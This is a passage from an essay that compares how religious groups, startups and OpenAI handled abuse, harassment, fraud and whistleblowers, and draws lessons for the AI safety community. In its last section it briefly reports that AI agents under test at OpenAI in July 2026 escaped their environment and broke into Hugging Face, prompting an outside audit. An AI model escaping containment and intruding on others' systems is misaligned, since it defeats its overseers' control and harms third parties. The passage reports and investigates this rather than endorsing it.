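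Smyth soon broke them. He kept in touch with several victims, and that July he took two of them to a Christian house party to help with the young people's programme. The group could punish him only by exposing him, and the longer they waited, the more of their own conduct they would have had to explain. Within weeks of the report, Eddison suggested that they remind Smyth of the risk they were running for him.

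Private warnings worked for a while. Winchester's headmaster banned Smyth from the college in September 1982. A Southampton church that was considering hiring him dropped the idea after Fletcher and a former school chaplain warned its leader. Smyth also left the committee of a national evangelistic campaign when a member confronted him. In each case, someone in the whisper network knew someone at the organization.

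In 1984 Smyth moved to Zimbabwe with his family to work for African Enterprise, a mission organization. Eddison had raised the idea of his going abroad two years earlier, but Makin found no other evidence that anyone pressed Smyth to leave. That May, David MacInnes, a clergyman who knew about the abuse, warned Michael Cassidy of African Enterprise. MacInnes reported afterwards that the plans were "far too advanced to be reversed".

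Smyth ran camps for boys in Zimbabwe and continued his abuse there. A 16-year-old, Guide Nyachuru, died at one of the camps in circumstances that Makin calls suspicious. An attempt to prosecute Smyth failed, and in 2001 he moved to South Africa. About 30 victims are known in Britain and about 85 in Africa, though the true total "likely runs much higher", according to the review as quoted by The Independent. Smyth therefore abused about three-quarters of his known victims after Ruston had sent out his report. That share could well be too low, because Makin did not examine the African cases in detail.

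### The broadcast and the resignation

The Church learned of the abuse again in 2012 and 2013, after a victim came forward. Makin found that from July 2013 the Church knew "at the highest level" and should have ensured a proper report to the British police and the South African authorities. The public heard about Smyth only in February 2017, when Channel 4 broadcast its investigation. He died in August 2018 without standing trial for his abuse in Britain.

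Makin's review appeared in November 2024, and Justin Welby announced within days that he would resign as Archbishop of Canterbury. Welby had known Smyth at the Iwerne camps. In 1981 a chaplain in Paris told him to keep away from Smyth, but Welby says the warning was vague and that he put it down to a clash of personalities.

According to Christian Today's *Church of England releases final report on Makin Review*, Welby admits that he "personally failed to ensure" an energetic investigation after 2013. But he disputes some of the findings and says later evidence confirmed that someone had reported the allegations to the authorities, and that the police had told the Church not to investigate in case it harmed their own inquiries. If so, the failure in 2013 was much less serious than the one in 1982, when nobody told the police. It would still have been worth asking the police every year what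 they were doing.

Makin made 27 recommendations, including one for an independent body to oversee how the Church protects people. In June 2026 the Church said it would accept 24 in full and three in part (Law & Religion UK, *Recommendations on Makin Review*, 2026).

### "The work of God"

Fletcher told the reviewers he had thought it "would do the work of God immense damage if this were public". He said this almost four decades later, but papers from 1982 support his account. In one handwritten note, Ruston considered "the effect on evangelism" if people found out about the beatings. Makin thinks the men may also have wanted to protect their own reputations.

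The leaders usually justified their silence by saying that the victims' parents wanted privacy. But they consulted three or perhaps four sets of parents, and one set favoured going to the authorities. Makin found no sign that they asked the victims, who were adults by then. Some victims have since said that they would not have wanted the police involved at the time. If the leaders had asked, they could honestly have given this as a reason for silence, and it would have been their best one.

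The choice in 1982 was between a scandal then and the risk of a much worse one later, because some two dozen victims already knew, as did the eight men, a few parents and soon a headmaster. Fletcher left out that risk when he compared a scandal with no scandal. Suppose the later scandal would do five times as much damage. Concealment then makes sense for the movement only if the chance of discovery is below one in five, even ignoring the harm to the victims. With that many people knowing, nobody could reasonably have put the chance so low.

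If clergymen had gone to the police within weeks of learning about the abuse in 1982, the story would have been that they reported a barrister who had abused a group of young men. Instead, Church Times' *‘Prolific, brutal and horrific’* (2024) reported that "powerful evangelical clergy" had covered up the abuse. *Conservative Evangelicals reckon with legacy of Smyth’s abuse and its cover up* (Davies, 2024) notes that those who knew included former leaders of many of the most influential conservative evangelical institutions in England. The silence was supposed to protect these institutions.

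The argument also overlooks that the victims were part of the camps' work, which was to give boys like them a lasting faith. Several told Makin that they had lost their faith, along with friends and the trust of their families. The beatings caused much of this, but secrecy made it worse. One man thought therapy before he left university would have helped him enormously. Another said his mother had worried for almost forty years about whether he was one of the victims, because nobody had told her. In the letters Makin saw, the group never mentioned a risk to Smyth's own children, though Smyth had beaten his son too.

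Fletcher was afraid of publicity, but a report to the police would not necessarily have brought any at first. A trial would certainly have made the news, but there might never have been one, since Makin accepts that police in 1982 might have treated the beatings as a matter between consenting adults. Some of the victims had been under 18, though, and even an abandoned investigation might have left a record for someone in Zimbabwe to find.

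One victim recalls that Peter Wells, another of the eight, made a different argument in 1982. Wells told him that it was no use going to the Church yet, but that Smyth would be "brought to account" once Iwerne men held senior positions. Justice for the people the movement had harmed would therefore depend on the movement's success. By the time a man from the camps became archbishop, Smyth had been abroad for almost thirty years.

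### Jean Vanier and his mentor

Jean Vanier, a Canadian former naval officer, opened the first L'Arche home in the French village of Trosly-Breuil in 1964. People with and without disabilities lived there together as equals, when many disabled people were shut away in institutions. The idea spread to several continents. Popes praised Vanier, his books and retreats drew large audiences, and by his death in 2019 many people considered him a saint.

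The L'Arche Study Commission's *Abuse and psychological coercion* (2023), the summary of a two-year inquiry by six academics, traces the abuse back to Thomas Philippe, a Dominican priest who became Vanier's spiritual guide in 1950. Philippe persuaded nuns and young laywomen that a private revelation from the Virgin Mary permitted sexual acts with him. Two women reported him in 1951. In 1956 the Holy Office, the Vatican department that dealt with such cases, found him guilty and barred him from all ministry. It also closed the student community near Paris that Philippe had founded and Vanier was by then running.

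The Holy Office did not publish its reasons for punishing Philippe. Some people close to him, including Vanier's parents, heard the charges but took them for slander. Vanier said the dispute was about doctrine. People could see that the Church had punished Philippe but not why, so his friends could present him as a persecuted holy man. The L'Arche Study Commission concluded that this was what allowed him to keep his reputation. At Harvard, by contrast, people had heard about Domínguez's offence but not his punishment.

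Vatican officials also had doubts about Vanier. In 1956 they would not let him become a priest without several years in a seminary, and in the 1970s they turned him down again. A cardinal who had worked on the original case wrote that nobody had accused Vanier of sexual misconduct, but that he might one day put his mentor's theories into practice. By then Vanier had been doing so for more than twenty years. The cardinal's concern kept him out of the priesthood, but this didn't protect the women who sought his guidance while he was a layman.

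### A secret inside an admired organization

After 1956, Philippe, Vanier and a small group of women kept meeting in secret, usually two to six times a year. Philippe once asked Vanier to bring mechanic's overalls that he could wear over his robe as a disguise. Researchers later found some 340 letters, mostly from Philippe and two of the women, in a file labelled "NFA", for "Not For All". The L'Arche Study Commission believes the group settled in Trosly-Breuil mainly to be with Philippe again, although they also sincerely wanted to help disabled people.

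Philippe lived at L'Arche until 1991. Most members did not know what the group believed, and ordinary life there gave them little reason to wonder. Everyone had a spiritual guide and met that person alone, so a young woman going to Vanier's room attracted no attention. Longstanding members who knew nothing recommended Philippe and Vanier to newcomers.

Nobody at L'Arche could supervise Vanier. He held all the main posts until 1980 and appointed most of the council meant to advise him. The people best placed to challenge him therefore owed him their positions, as with some founders in the AI safety community. International leaders recalled that even in the 1990s they could not make an important decision without his agreement. In his courses on leadership, he taught that leaders were chiefly responsible for limiting their own power.

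The L'Arche Study Commission identified at least 25 women with whom Vanier had some sexual or intimate physical contact, and it assumes there were more. The women in the documented cases were all adults without disabilities, and the commission knew of no abuse of disabled people. It also identified 23 women whom Philippe had abused.

Some of the women do not regard themselves as Vanier's victims. One at first described the relationship as deeply loving but later came to see it as abusive. The commission believed that a woman could not usually give valid consent to a man who was directing her spiritual life. Vanier told a psychiatrist who had worked for L'Arche that his conscience was clear and that he believed the women had consented freely.

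### Why the women were not heard

Many of the women could not tell whether anything was wrong. Judy Farquharson, whose testimony in 2016 was the first that L'Arche's leaders could examine, had assumed for years that the fault was hers and that she "did not have the right spirituality". Others blamed their distress on a lack of faith. A complaint can fail at this first step if the person harmed doesn't recognize that something is wrong. Vanier's reputation made recognizing it much harder, because doubting what he did meant doubting a man whom popes admired.

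A few words from someone else were sometimes enough for a victim to break away. In 1980 a friend bluntly asked one of Philippe's victims what happened when she prayed with him, then told her that it did not come from God. The victim saw at once that her friend was right and never went back to Philippe for guidance. The friend knew what to ask because she had confronted Philippe herself some years earlier.

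Women who spoke to people in authority had less luck. One told an abbot who knew Vanier, and the abbot said she was making it up. Another told a priest in 2010. He agreed it was not good but offered no help, so she wrote to Vanier and handed him the letter herself. Vanier read it and said, "I thought that it was good."

Several senior members told the L'Arche Study Commission that Vanier, God and L'Arche had become so closely connected in their minds that they wondered whether they could break with one and keep the others.

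### From waiting to publishing

In 2014 L'Arche's leaders relied on the Church to investigate Philippe, who had died in the 1990s. The investigator met 13 people and identified nine victims, but did not question Vanier, Philippe's closest follower. L'Arche made the result public in 2015, which encouraged other women to speak.

In December 2014, a first woman told the leaders about Vanier himself. She wanted to stay anonymous and asked them not to use what she had told them. Farquharson gave her testimony in May 2016 and was willing for only a small circle of leaders to know. An outside psychologist and a psychoanalyst advised caution, and the Dominicans refused to open their files on Philippe. The leaders decided to wait for more information. They met Vanier regularly to question him, and he told them as little as he could.

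L'Arche's leaders had good reason to respect both women's wishes. But they could have hired an outside investigator in 2016 without naming either woman, and the investigator could then have invited others to come forward. The L'Arche Study Commission thinks that affection for Vanier and concern for the unity of L'Arche held the leaders back. In March 2019, almost three years later, a new testimony persuaded them to hand the matter to outsiders.

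They announced the inquiry that June, a few weeks after Vanier's death. Anglican Ink's *The Study Commission presents its report on Jean Vanier and Thomas* says that an independent body and a historian carried it out. In February 2020 L'Arche published the findings, which were based on consistent accounts from six women. L'Arche then appointed the Study Commission to find out how the abuse had lasted so long. The commission chose its own methods, read about 1,400 private letters and interviewed 89 people. Its full report, which L'Arche put online in January 2023, is about 900 pages long.

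A retired member of L'Arche coordinated the commission's work but did not write any of the report, and a separate panel of scholars reviewed the work as it went along. The commission did not look into abuse unconnected with Vanier or Philippe. It criticized how the leaders of L'Arche, which had appointed it, handled the earlier complaints. Banerjee (2023), in *Report finds that L’Arche co-founder Jean Vanier sexually abused 25 women*, reported that the commission found no sign of a cover-up beyond the small group around the two men.

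L'Arche's two international leaders wrote that what justified the organization was "not its founder, but the life of its members" (quoted in L'Arche's *The Study Commission presents its report on Jean Vanier and Thomas*). Fletcher's group never separated its work from him in this way. L'Arche's leaders could do so more easily once Vanier was dead and could no longer object or resign. They had decided while he was alive to bring in outsiders, but nobody can know whether they would have published so much had he lived.

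### What would have helped in each case

The people in charge at Iwerne believed the complaints almost immediately. A more welcoming complaints process or a few more witnesses would have changed little, because Ruston's report had already convinced them. The victims needed someone with a duty to act and nothing to lose if the camps closed, and any of the eight could have found such a person by calling the police.

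At L'Arche most complaints never got that far. Each woman had only her own word against Vanier's reputation, and many did not know there were others. Six consistent accounts were much harder to dismiss than one, so bringing the women's accounts together sooner would have helped.

The two cases overlap in some ways. Vatican officials believed the women who reported Philippe in the 1950s but kept the reasons for his punishment secret, much as Ruston's group did with Smyth. Smyth also benefited from his standing. The men who had discovered the beatings asked his advice on how to explain them, and Fletcher apologized to him.

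### How far a research community is comparable

Iwerne's leaders picked out a few talented young people, gave them a great deal of attention and hoped they would go on to influence important institutions, a strategy that would be familiar to many people in AI safety. This gives mentors unusual power in any field. But many of Smyth's victims were schoolboys living away from their parents, and he began grooming some at 13, whereas research fellows are usually adults who can look up their legal rights and leave.

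Religious authority also differs in kind from a senior researcher's authority. Vanier told one woman that he and Jesus were "not two" but one, and she had no way to check. Rivals can criticize a senior researcher's claims, and a junior colleague can win an argument by finding a mistake. This protects people less well when the issue is the researcher's private behavior. Still, people can keep working in AI safety without believing that a mentor speaks for God.

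Leaving an AI safety community is also easier than leaving L'Arche. A member who left L'Arche could lose home, friends and work, and might feel they were turning their back on God. An AI safety researcher may lose friends and a sense of purpose, but can often find a well-paid job elsewhere in the technology industry.

Concealment may in one respect be more tempting in AI safety than the religious cases suggest. A church expects to exist in forty years, so it has reason to worry about a scandal that breaks then. Someone who thinks the decisive events in AI will happen within five years may not care about a scandal in ten. The calculation about Fletcher's choice would then no longer be a reason against silence, because the damage would come too late to affect the mission.

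Two objections remain. A man like Smyth can hurt many people in five years. Also, much of AI safety consists of asking governments and the public to trust warnings they cannot easily check, and a group that hid abuse to protect its work would have trouble convincing a regulator that it would report a failed safety test.

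## Two startups: Uber and Theranos

The men who ran the Iwerne camps said they kept quiet about John Smyth to protect the work of God. At the ride-hailing company Uber, according to a former engineer, managers protected a man accused of harassment because he was good at his job. At Theranos, a blood-testing company, two junior laboratory workers found that the tests were unreliable but could not get anyone in charge to listen. The Uber engineer eventually published her story, and one of the Theranos workers wrote to a government regulator.

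### Susan Fowler's reports

Susan Fowler joined Uber in November 2015 and described her time there in *Reflecting on one very, very strange year at Uber*, a blog post published on 19 February 2017. On her first day with a new team, her manager made clear over company chat that he wanted to have sex with her. She took screenshots and reported him to HR. By her account, HR and senior managers agreed that this was sexual harassment, but said he would get only a warning because it was his first offence and he "was a high performer". She could move to another team, or stay and probably get a poor review from him. One HR representative told her that a bad review would not be retaliation, because she had "been given an option".

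Fowler moved to another team. Over the next few months, she met other women who said they had reported the same man, some of them before she joined Uber. When someone reported him again, HR still called it his first offence. Several of the women then booked separate meetings with HR. The representative who met Fowler told her that nobody else had reported him and that the other women had nothing bad to say about him. He later left Uber, and Fowler does not know why. She did not name him, and he does not seem to have given his side in public.

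Poor record-keeping could explain why HR kept calling it a first offence, but it does not easily explain what the representative said about the other women, since those meetings had only just happened. The women discovered the pattern by talking to one another. Fowler writes that at a later meeting HR asked her how often Uber's women engineers talked and which chat rooms and email addresses they used.

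Managers blocked Fowler's transfer to another team despite a perfect performance score, then lowered the score after her next review. As a result, she lost her place on a Stanford graduate course that Uber was paying for. She also sent HR an email exchange in which a director refused to buy leather jackets for the six women in a department that had ordered them for more than 120 men. Within a week, her manager warned her that Uber could fire her if she reported his boss again. Fowler says that HR and the chief technology officer both admitted the threat was illegal but did nothing. Someone later told her that this manager was a high performer too.

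That reasoning was poor even on commercial grounds, because it covered only the accused man's output and left out the work lost when other people leave. Fowler was an expert in the project her first team was struggling to finish, and Uber dealt with the harassment by letting her leave the team. Women made up over 25% of her part of the company when she joined and 3% on her last day, though she attributes the drop to general chaos as well as sexism.

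### The two law firms

MetaFilter's thread *Reflecting On One Very, Very Strange Year At Uber* (2017) includes the reply of Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and chief executive, who called what Fowler described "abhorrent" and said he had never heard of it before. His claim is consistent with her account, in which the complaints did not reach him.

Uber hired two law firms. Covington & Burling, where the former US attorney general Eric Holder was a partner, reviewed the company's culture and procedures, and Perkins Coie examined 215 individual complaints going back to 2012. General Counsel News' *Uber Fires 20 Employees After Harassment Probe* breaks them down into 54 about discrimination, 47 about sexual harassment, 45 about unprofessional behaviour, 33 about bullying and 36 about other matters. By 6 June 2017 Uber had fired 20 people, sent 31 for counselling or training and given seven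 written warnings. It had taken no action on 100 complaints, and PYMNTS's *Uber Fires 20 After Sexual Harassment Investigation* reports that 57 were still open.

Uber acted on 58 of the 158 complaints it had finished reviewing, or 37%. The other 100 could include false complaints, true ones that nobody could prove and some that Uber had already settled, so the figure doesn't show how many complaints were true. A Perkins Coie partner said that some of those fired had retaliated against people who complained, according to The Columbian's *Uber fires 20 employees after law firm's probe* (2017), so Fowler was evidently not the only person to describe retaliation.

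Covington interviewed more than 200 current and former employees and searched databases of over 3 million documents. Uber published the recommendations but not the full report, which DW's *Uber boss Kalanick steps down for a while* says was to protect the complainants' privacy. Readers therefore cannot tell which of Fowler's claims the investigators confirmed. But several of Covington & Burling's recommendations match her story closely:

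- HR should use complaint-tracking software that shows earlier complaints about the same person.
- Uber should treat high performers like everyone else when it upholds a complaint.
- Someone independent should review transfer requests, in case a manager is blocking one for improper reasons.
- Lawyers should check any plan to dismiss a person who has raised a concern about harassment.
- Compliance staff or an ombudsman should be able to reach the board's audit committee without going through the chief executive.

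Covington also recommended that the board appoint more independent directors, drop company values that people had used to excuse bad behaviour, such as "Toe-Stepping", and consider giving some of Kalanick's responsibilities to others. The board adopted all the recommendations unanimously, and Kalanick took a leave of absence. One recommendation was weak because it gave HR as an example of a neutral third party that could interview people who were leaving, and Fowler is unlikely to have considered HR neutral.

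### Do complaint procedures and training work?

Much of Covington's plan consisted of a better complaint procedure and more training. Most large American employers already had both. *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019) examined what happened at 805 private employers that adopted such programmes between 1971 and 2002.

Harassment is hard to count, partly because a new procedure can increase complaints even while behaviour improves. Dobbin and Kalev instead measured the share of managers who were women. Harassment often makes women quit, so a programme that reduces it should leave more of them in management. They asked each employer when it had introduced each programme, and took the make-up of its management from its annual reports to the government. They estimated how that make-up changed after a programme began, adjusting for the employer's other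 policies and for trends in its state and industry.

The table combines their results with the percentages in their later article for managers, *Why Sexual Harassment Programs Backfire* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2020).

| Programme | Average change in women managers | Where the change was strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Formal grievance procedure | Fewer Asian-American women, with no clear change for other groups | Firms with the fewest women managers, which lost 14% of black, 10% of Hispanic and 10% of Asian-American women managers |
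| Training for managers | Over 6% more white women, and about 5% more black and Asian-American women | 16% more white women in firms with the fewest women managers, and 14–16% more women from each minority group in firms with the most |
| Training for all employees | Over 5% fewer white women | Firms with the most women managers |

These are relative changes, so if 10 in every 1,000 managers at a firm were black women, a 14% fall would leave between eight and nine.

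Dobbin and Kalev think the two kinds of training have different effects because they treat trainees differently. Manager training teaches people to spot trouble among others and step in. Training for ordinary staff usually consists of a list of forbidden acts, which treats the men as suspects, and in some experiments the men most inclined to harass became more accepting of harassment afterwards. Earlier surveys had found that women who used grievance procedures often suffered retaliation and rarely saw the harasser moved or fired. Adding manager training did not improve the results of grievance procedures.

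The study cannot show that the programmes caused these changes. A firm may set up a procedure because harassment has become a serious problem, in which case women might have left anyway. The measure also misses harassment of women who were never likely to become managers. Dobbin and Kalev estimated the effects of three programmes on four groups of women in four kinds of firm, and two or three of those 48 estimates would look significant by chance even if no programme had any effect. The results for manager training are more convincing than most because they are positive on average for three of the four groups.

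Their 2020 article overstates the findings. It calls the standard programmes "managerial snake oil" and says that the total number of women in management fell after firms adopted grievance procedures. In the original paper, the average decline was clear only for Asian-American women. The study also compares firms that had a procedure with firms that did not, so it cannot distinguish a good procedure from one like Uber's. Nearly all the employers had at least 100 workers, so the study is a poor guide for an AI safety nonprofit of 20.

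As an alternative, Dobbin and Kalev recommend an ombuds office, which sits outside the chain of command and hears complaints in confidence. Uber's board created one. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened one in 1973, and by the early 1980s it was hearing 500 complaints a year. More than 90% of its users wanted an informal process. MIT's figures show that people will use an ombuds office, but Dobbin and Kalev did not test whether it reduces harassment, which they did test for the other programmes. In the Cotton-Barratt case, Julia Wise offered much the same confidential, informal help, and he later behaved in similar ways again.

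### Doubts in the laboratory at Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos and ran it with its president, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani. She said its machine, the Edison, could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. Erika Cheung joined as a laboratory assistant in 2013, straight from university, turning down other offers because Holmes's charisma and success had impressed her. She later testified that the Edison could run only a few of the roughly 90 tests the company offered (The Irish Times' *Theranos whistleblower testifies she was alarmed by company's blood tests*). Theranos ran the others on conventional machines or sent them elsewhere.

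Cheung also testified that laboratory staff sometimes deleted outlying results so that the Edison would pass its quality checks. In these checks, staff test a sample whose true value they know. If the true value is 100 and six readings come back as 97, 103, 99, 101, 140 and 62, the standard deviation is about 25% of the average. Deleting the last two readings lowers it to under 3%, which makes the machine look excellent. But a patient gets only one reading, and it could be as far off as the two that were deleted.

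Tyler Shultz, who also worked there, noticed that Theranos was discarding outliers from reports meant to show its tests were accurate. He took this to Holmes, who sent him to the vice-president for biostatistics. According to KQED's *Theranos Whistleblower Was George Shultz Grandson*, the vice-president told him that later tests had cleared up the ambiguous results. On 11 April 2014 Shultz emailed Holmes, saying the company had doctored research and ignored failed quality checks. She forwarded the email to Balwani, who mocked Shultz's grasp of mathematics and laboratory science. Techdirt's *Theranos's Insane Campaign To Punish Whistleblower* quotes Balwani as saying he had spent time on a reply only "because you are Mr. Shultz's grandson". Shultz resigned that day.

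Cheung had also raised concerns with Balwani. She testified that he asked what made her think she was qualified to judge, and told her to process patients' samples "without question" if she wanted to keep her job (MassDevice's *Theranos whistleblower testifies to blood analyzer inaccuracies in Elizabeth Holmes fraud trial*). She left the same month as Shultz.

### The grandfather on the board

Cheung and George Shultz's grandson could take their complaint directly to a director, which few junior employees can do. Shultz, a former US secretary of state, sat on the Theranos board, and the two explained the problems to him over dinner at his house. Cheung told him that the company's demonstrations were a façade. Visitors saw a drop of blood go into an Edison, but staff then carried the cartridge downstairs and ran the test on modified machines from other manufacturers (KTVU's *Elizabeth Holmes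 Trial*).

George Shultz did not believe the two employees. He had also recruited many of the board's famous members, including Henry Kissinger and William Perry. In an interview with Michigan Public (2022), Tyler Shultz recalled telling him, "I know you brought all your friends into this", and urging him to get them out as well. The two employees got the meeting only because of the family tie, but George Shultz's ties to Holmes and the other directors made him a poor judge of what they told him.

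He could have tested Theranos's results instead of choosing between his grandson and Holmes. He could have asked 50 volunteers for blood, had Theranos and an outside laboratory each test half of every sample, and compared the answers. Cheung had already done something like this by accident with her own blood, when the Edison showed a vitamin D deficiency and a conventional test did not. Directors can usually test a claim that a machine does not work, so they have less excuse for relying on personal trust than when they hear that a colleague has harassed someone, which no such test can settle.

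### Secrecy and legal threats

Theranos kept its teams apart. In an internal email thread (Theranos, 2014), later a trial exhibit, an executive wrote that only one person in the patient laboratory needed to know "our secret sauce", and that staff who had checked the tests should sign a trade-secret document. Companies have good reasons to protect inventions, but people who handle patients' samples without knowing how the machine works find it harder to tell a fault from a feature they don't understand. The separation also let managers tell junior staff that they had not seen enough to judge.

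In a talk reported in Boston College's *Theranos Whistleblower Shares His Story*, Tyler Shultz said that Theranos employees could not even say where they worked. When Theranos sued a group of former employees, it emailed the whole company about the lawsuit, which Shultz took as a warning that he could be next. Confidentiality terms later caused a dispute at OpenAI too.

Shultz had complained to New York State under an alias. Theranos accused him of breaking his confidentiality agreement and leaking trade secrets. He says Theranos's lawyers pressed him to name other whistleblowers and that the company hired private investigators to follow him. He and his parents spent more than $400,000 on legal fees. For over a year he and his grandfather communicated mainly through lawyers, and he missed his grandfather's 95th birthday party. Cheung received a warning letter in June 2015, more than a year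 after she had left.

Both of them spoke out despite the pressure, but it must have made doing so much harder. Shultz became a source for *The Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing its investigation of Theranos in October 2015. His parents could help with the legal bills. A laboratory assistant without that help might reasonably have signed whatever the lawyers presented.

### The inspection

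In 2015 Cheung wrote to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that certifies American medical laboratories. The Irish Times reports that her letter prompted a surprise inspection, but the agency's letter to the company, CMS (2016), calls it a "recertification and complaint survey". Probably a routine check was due and Cheung's complaint changed what the inspectors looked for. They finished the on-site part on 20 November 2015, 19 months after Cheung and Shultz had left. The *Journal* had published articles by then, which may also have made the agency more thorough.

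In January 2016 CMS told Theranos that its laboratory in Newark, California, failed five basic conditions of certification and that the failings in blood-cell testing put patients in immediate jeopardy. Theranos replied in February, and CMS rejected the reply in March in a letter that answered it point by point. Theranos had cited exhibits that were not in the package and had written "No patient impact is expected" without showing how it knew. In one outside accuracy check, four of five results for troponin, a protein that doctors use to detect heart attacks, fell outside the range for all participating laboratories. For one version of the Edison, Theranos proposed to void patients' results if the readings in a batch of quality checks had a standard deviation above 30% of their average, a limit that the six invented readings above would not have exceeded.

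Some of the faults involved conventional Siemens machines rather than the Edison. An inspector investigating one complaint can find other problems that the complainant never saw.

After the inspection, Theranos voided two years of Edison results, according to RAPS's *Democrats Tell FDA, CMS to Hand Over Theranos Data*. In July 2016 CMS set a fine of $10,000 a day and moved to revoke the laboratory's certificate, which would have barred its owners from running any laboratory for two years. The Scientist's *Theranos in Hot Water with CMS* reports that in a later settlement, CMS dropped the revocation and cut the penalty to $30,000, and Theranos agreed to stay out of clinical laboratories for two years. Juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of fraud in 2022.

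The CMS inspection did not confirm everything the two employees had said. Theranos pointed out that CMS had made no findings on several allegations in the press, including that someone had deleted quality-control data and that managers had told staff to keep testing patients despite signs of trouble. At the trial, Holmes's lawyer argued that Cheung had been a junior employee who saw only a small part of the company, and that Holmes and others were trying to fix the errors (Courthouse News).

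Cheung only had to give the inspectors a good reason to look. They could enter the laboratory, demand its records and threaten its certificate, whether or not Balwani thought her qualified. Her limited view would have been a serious problem if the agency had relied on her word alone.

### Publishing and going to a regulator

Both companies had evidence in their own files and dismissed the people who pointed to it. Uber's HR relented only after Fowler's post had made the harassment more embarrassing than losing a few high performers. Uber hired Holder the day after the post appeared. However, Fowler was already safe in a new job when she published it, and Uber was so well known that newspapers were bound to cover the story. A post about an obscure startup might have had no effect.

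A regulator does not need a large audience to act, and a complainant can write to one without accusing anybody in public. But it may be slow, and it considers only the rules it enforces. CMS could close a laboratory over bad quality control, but bullying or lying to investors there would have been outside its remit. It also depended on insiders for information, since inspectors cannot ask to see a room they do not know exists. One allegation in the press was that Theranos had improperly hidden the existence of the laboratory that held its own machines, though CMS again made no finding on this.

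People who report harassment have no close equivalent of this route. American employees can complain to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates and can sue, but companies don't need its certification to stay open. Uber's investigators had broad access to people and documents because the company had asked them to investigate. The board decided what they would examine and how much the public would learn.

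## A frontier AI company: OpenAI, 2024–2026

Theranos used confidentiality agreements and legal threats against former laboratory workers. Staff who left OpenAI before May 2024 could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticize the company. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. One of them says the company objected to how he had talked to an outside evaluator, which was part of his job.

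The concerns in this case are about institutional misconduct, and often about dangers that may not break any law.

### The exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether former employees never criticized OpenAI because they were content or because they had signed the agreement.

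Departing OpenAI employees who refused to sign the company's agreement to stay silent risked losing equity they already owned. Companies often offer severance pay in exchange for silence instead, and an employee who declines it is no worse off than before. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign even though he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

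Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. He may have signed them without reading closely, as executives often do. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI had dropped the terms and begun telling former employees that it was releasing them from their promises.

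That July, whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements had also required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

The threat could deter employees from speaking even if OpenAI never carried it out, because they could not know that it would not. Many people at OpenAI must have seen the terms, since everyone who left was asked to sign them, but the company withdrew them only after a journalist obtained the documents.

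### A right to warn

In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reprinted. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was too narrow because it mostly covers illegal acts, and no law yet dealt with many of the risks that worried them. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

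- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding money
- to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization
- to support a culture in which staff can criticize the company openly
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The last of these is the hardest for a company to accept, because it lets the employee decide when the other channels have failed. OpenAI said that it welcomed debate and already had an anonymous hotline. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories accused the company of recklessness but offered few details. That made the accusation hard to judge, but the signatories also said that confidentiality agreements silenced them, which would help explain the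 missing details.

Later in 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. Staff can report concerns to a manager, human resources, the legal team or the hotline. The policy forbids retaliation and confirms that employees may also report to government agencies. Publishing it let outsiders compare the company's conduct with its promises. However, the policy does not give staff an independent recipient for their concerns, which the letter had asked for.

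Some people doubted that the culture had changed. That August, two years before the dismissals, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on AI risks. He also said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what staff could publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

An earlier firing had also raised the question of what staff could share. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He said HR had warned him for sending the board a memo about weak security, and that the company accused him of leaking because he had shown a planning document on safety to three outside researchers. He said he had removed sensitive details first and that such sharing was normal. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

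### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from the environment where OpenAI was testing them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. METR published its report in late August. On 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) released a letter telling OpenAI that, according to new reporting and research, the company might have limited the audit.

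About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

OpenAI said at the time that the fired researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It has since called this a breach of trust and said that a "thorough investigation" found violations of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations,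 but it did not say what they were or link the firings to METR (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on social media. The last column of the table lists records that could help settle each dispute.

| | Conduct the researcher describes | The researcher's explanation | Records that would help |
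|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Communicating with METR. He says OpenAI gave this as the reason, out loud and not in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he made every effort to follow the policies as they then stood | His messages, and the dated rules on dealing with evaluators |
| Wang | Opening a sensitive email sent to an executive | She had access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. She clicked by accident and told the executive within minutes | The request to IT and the email system's logs |
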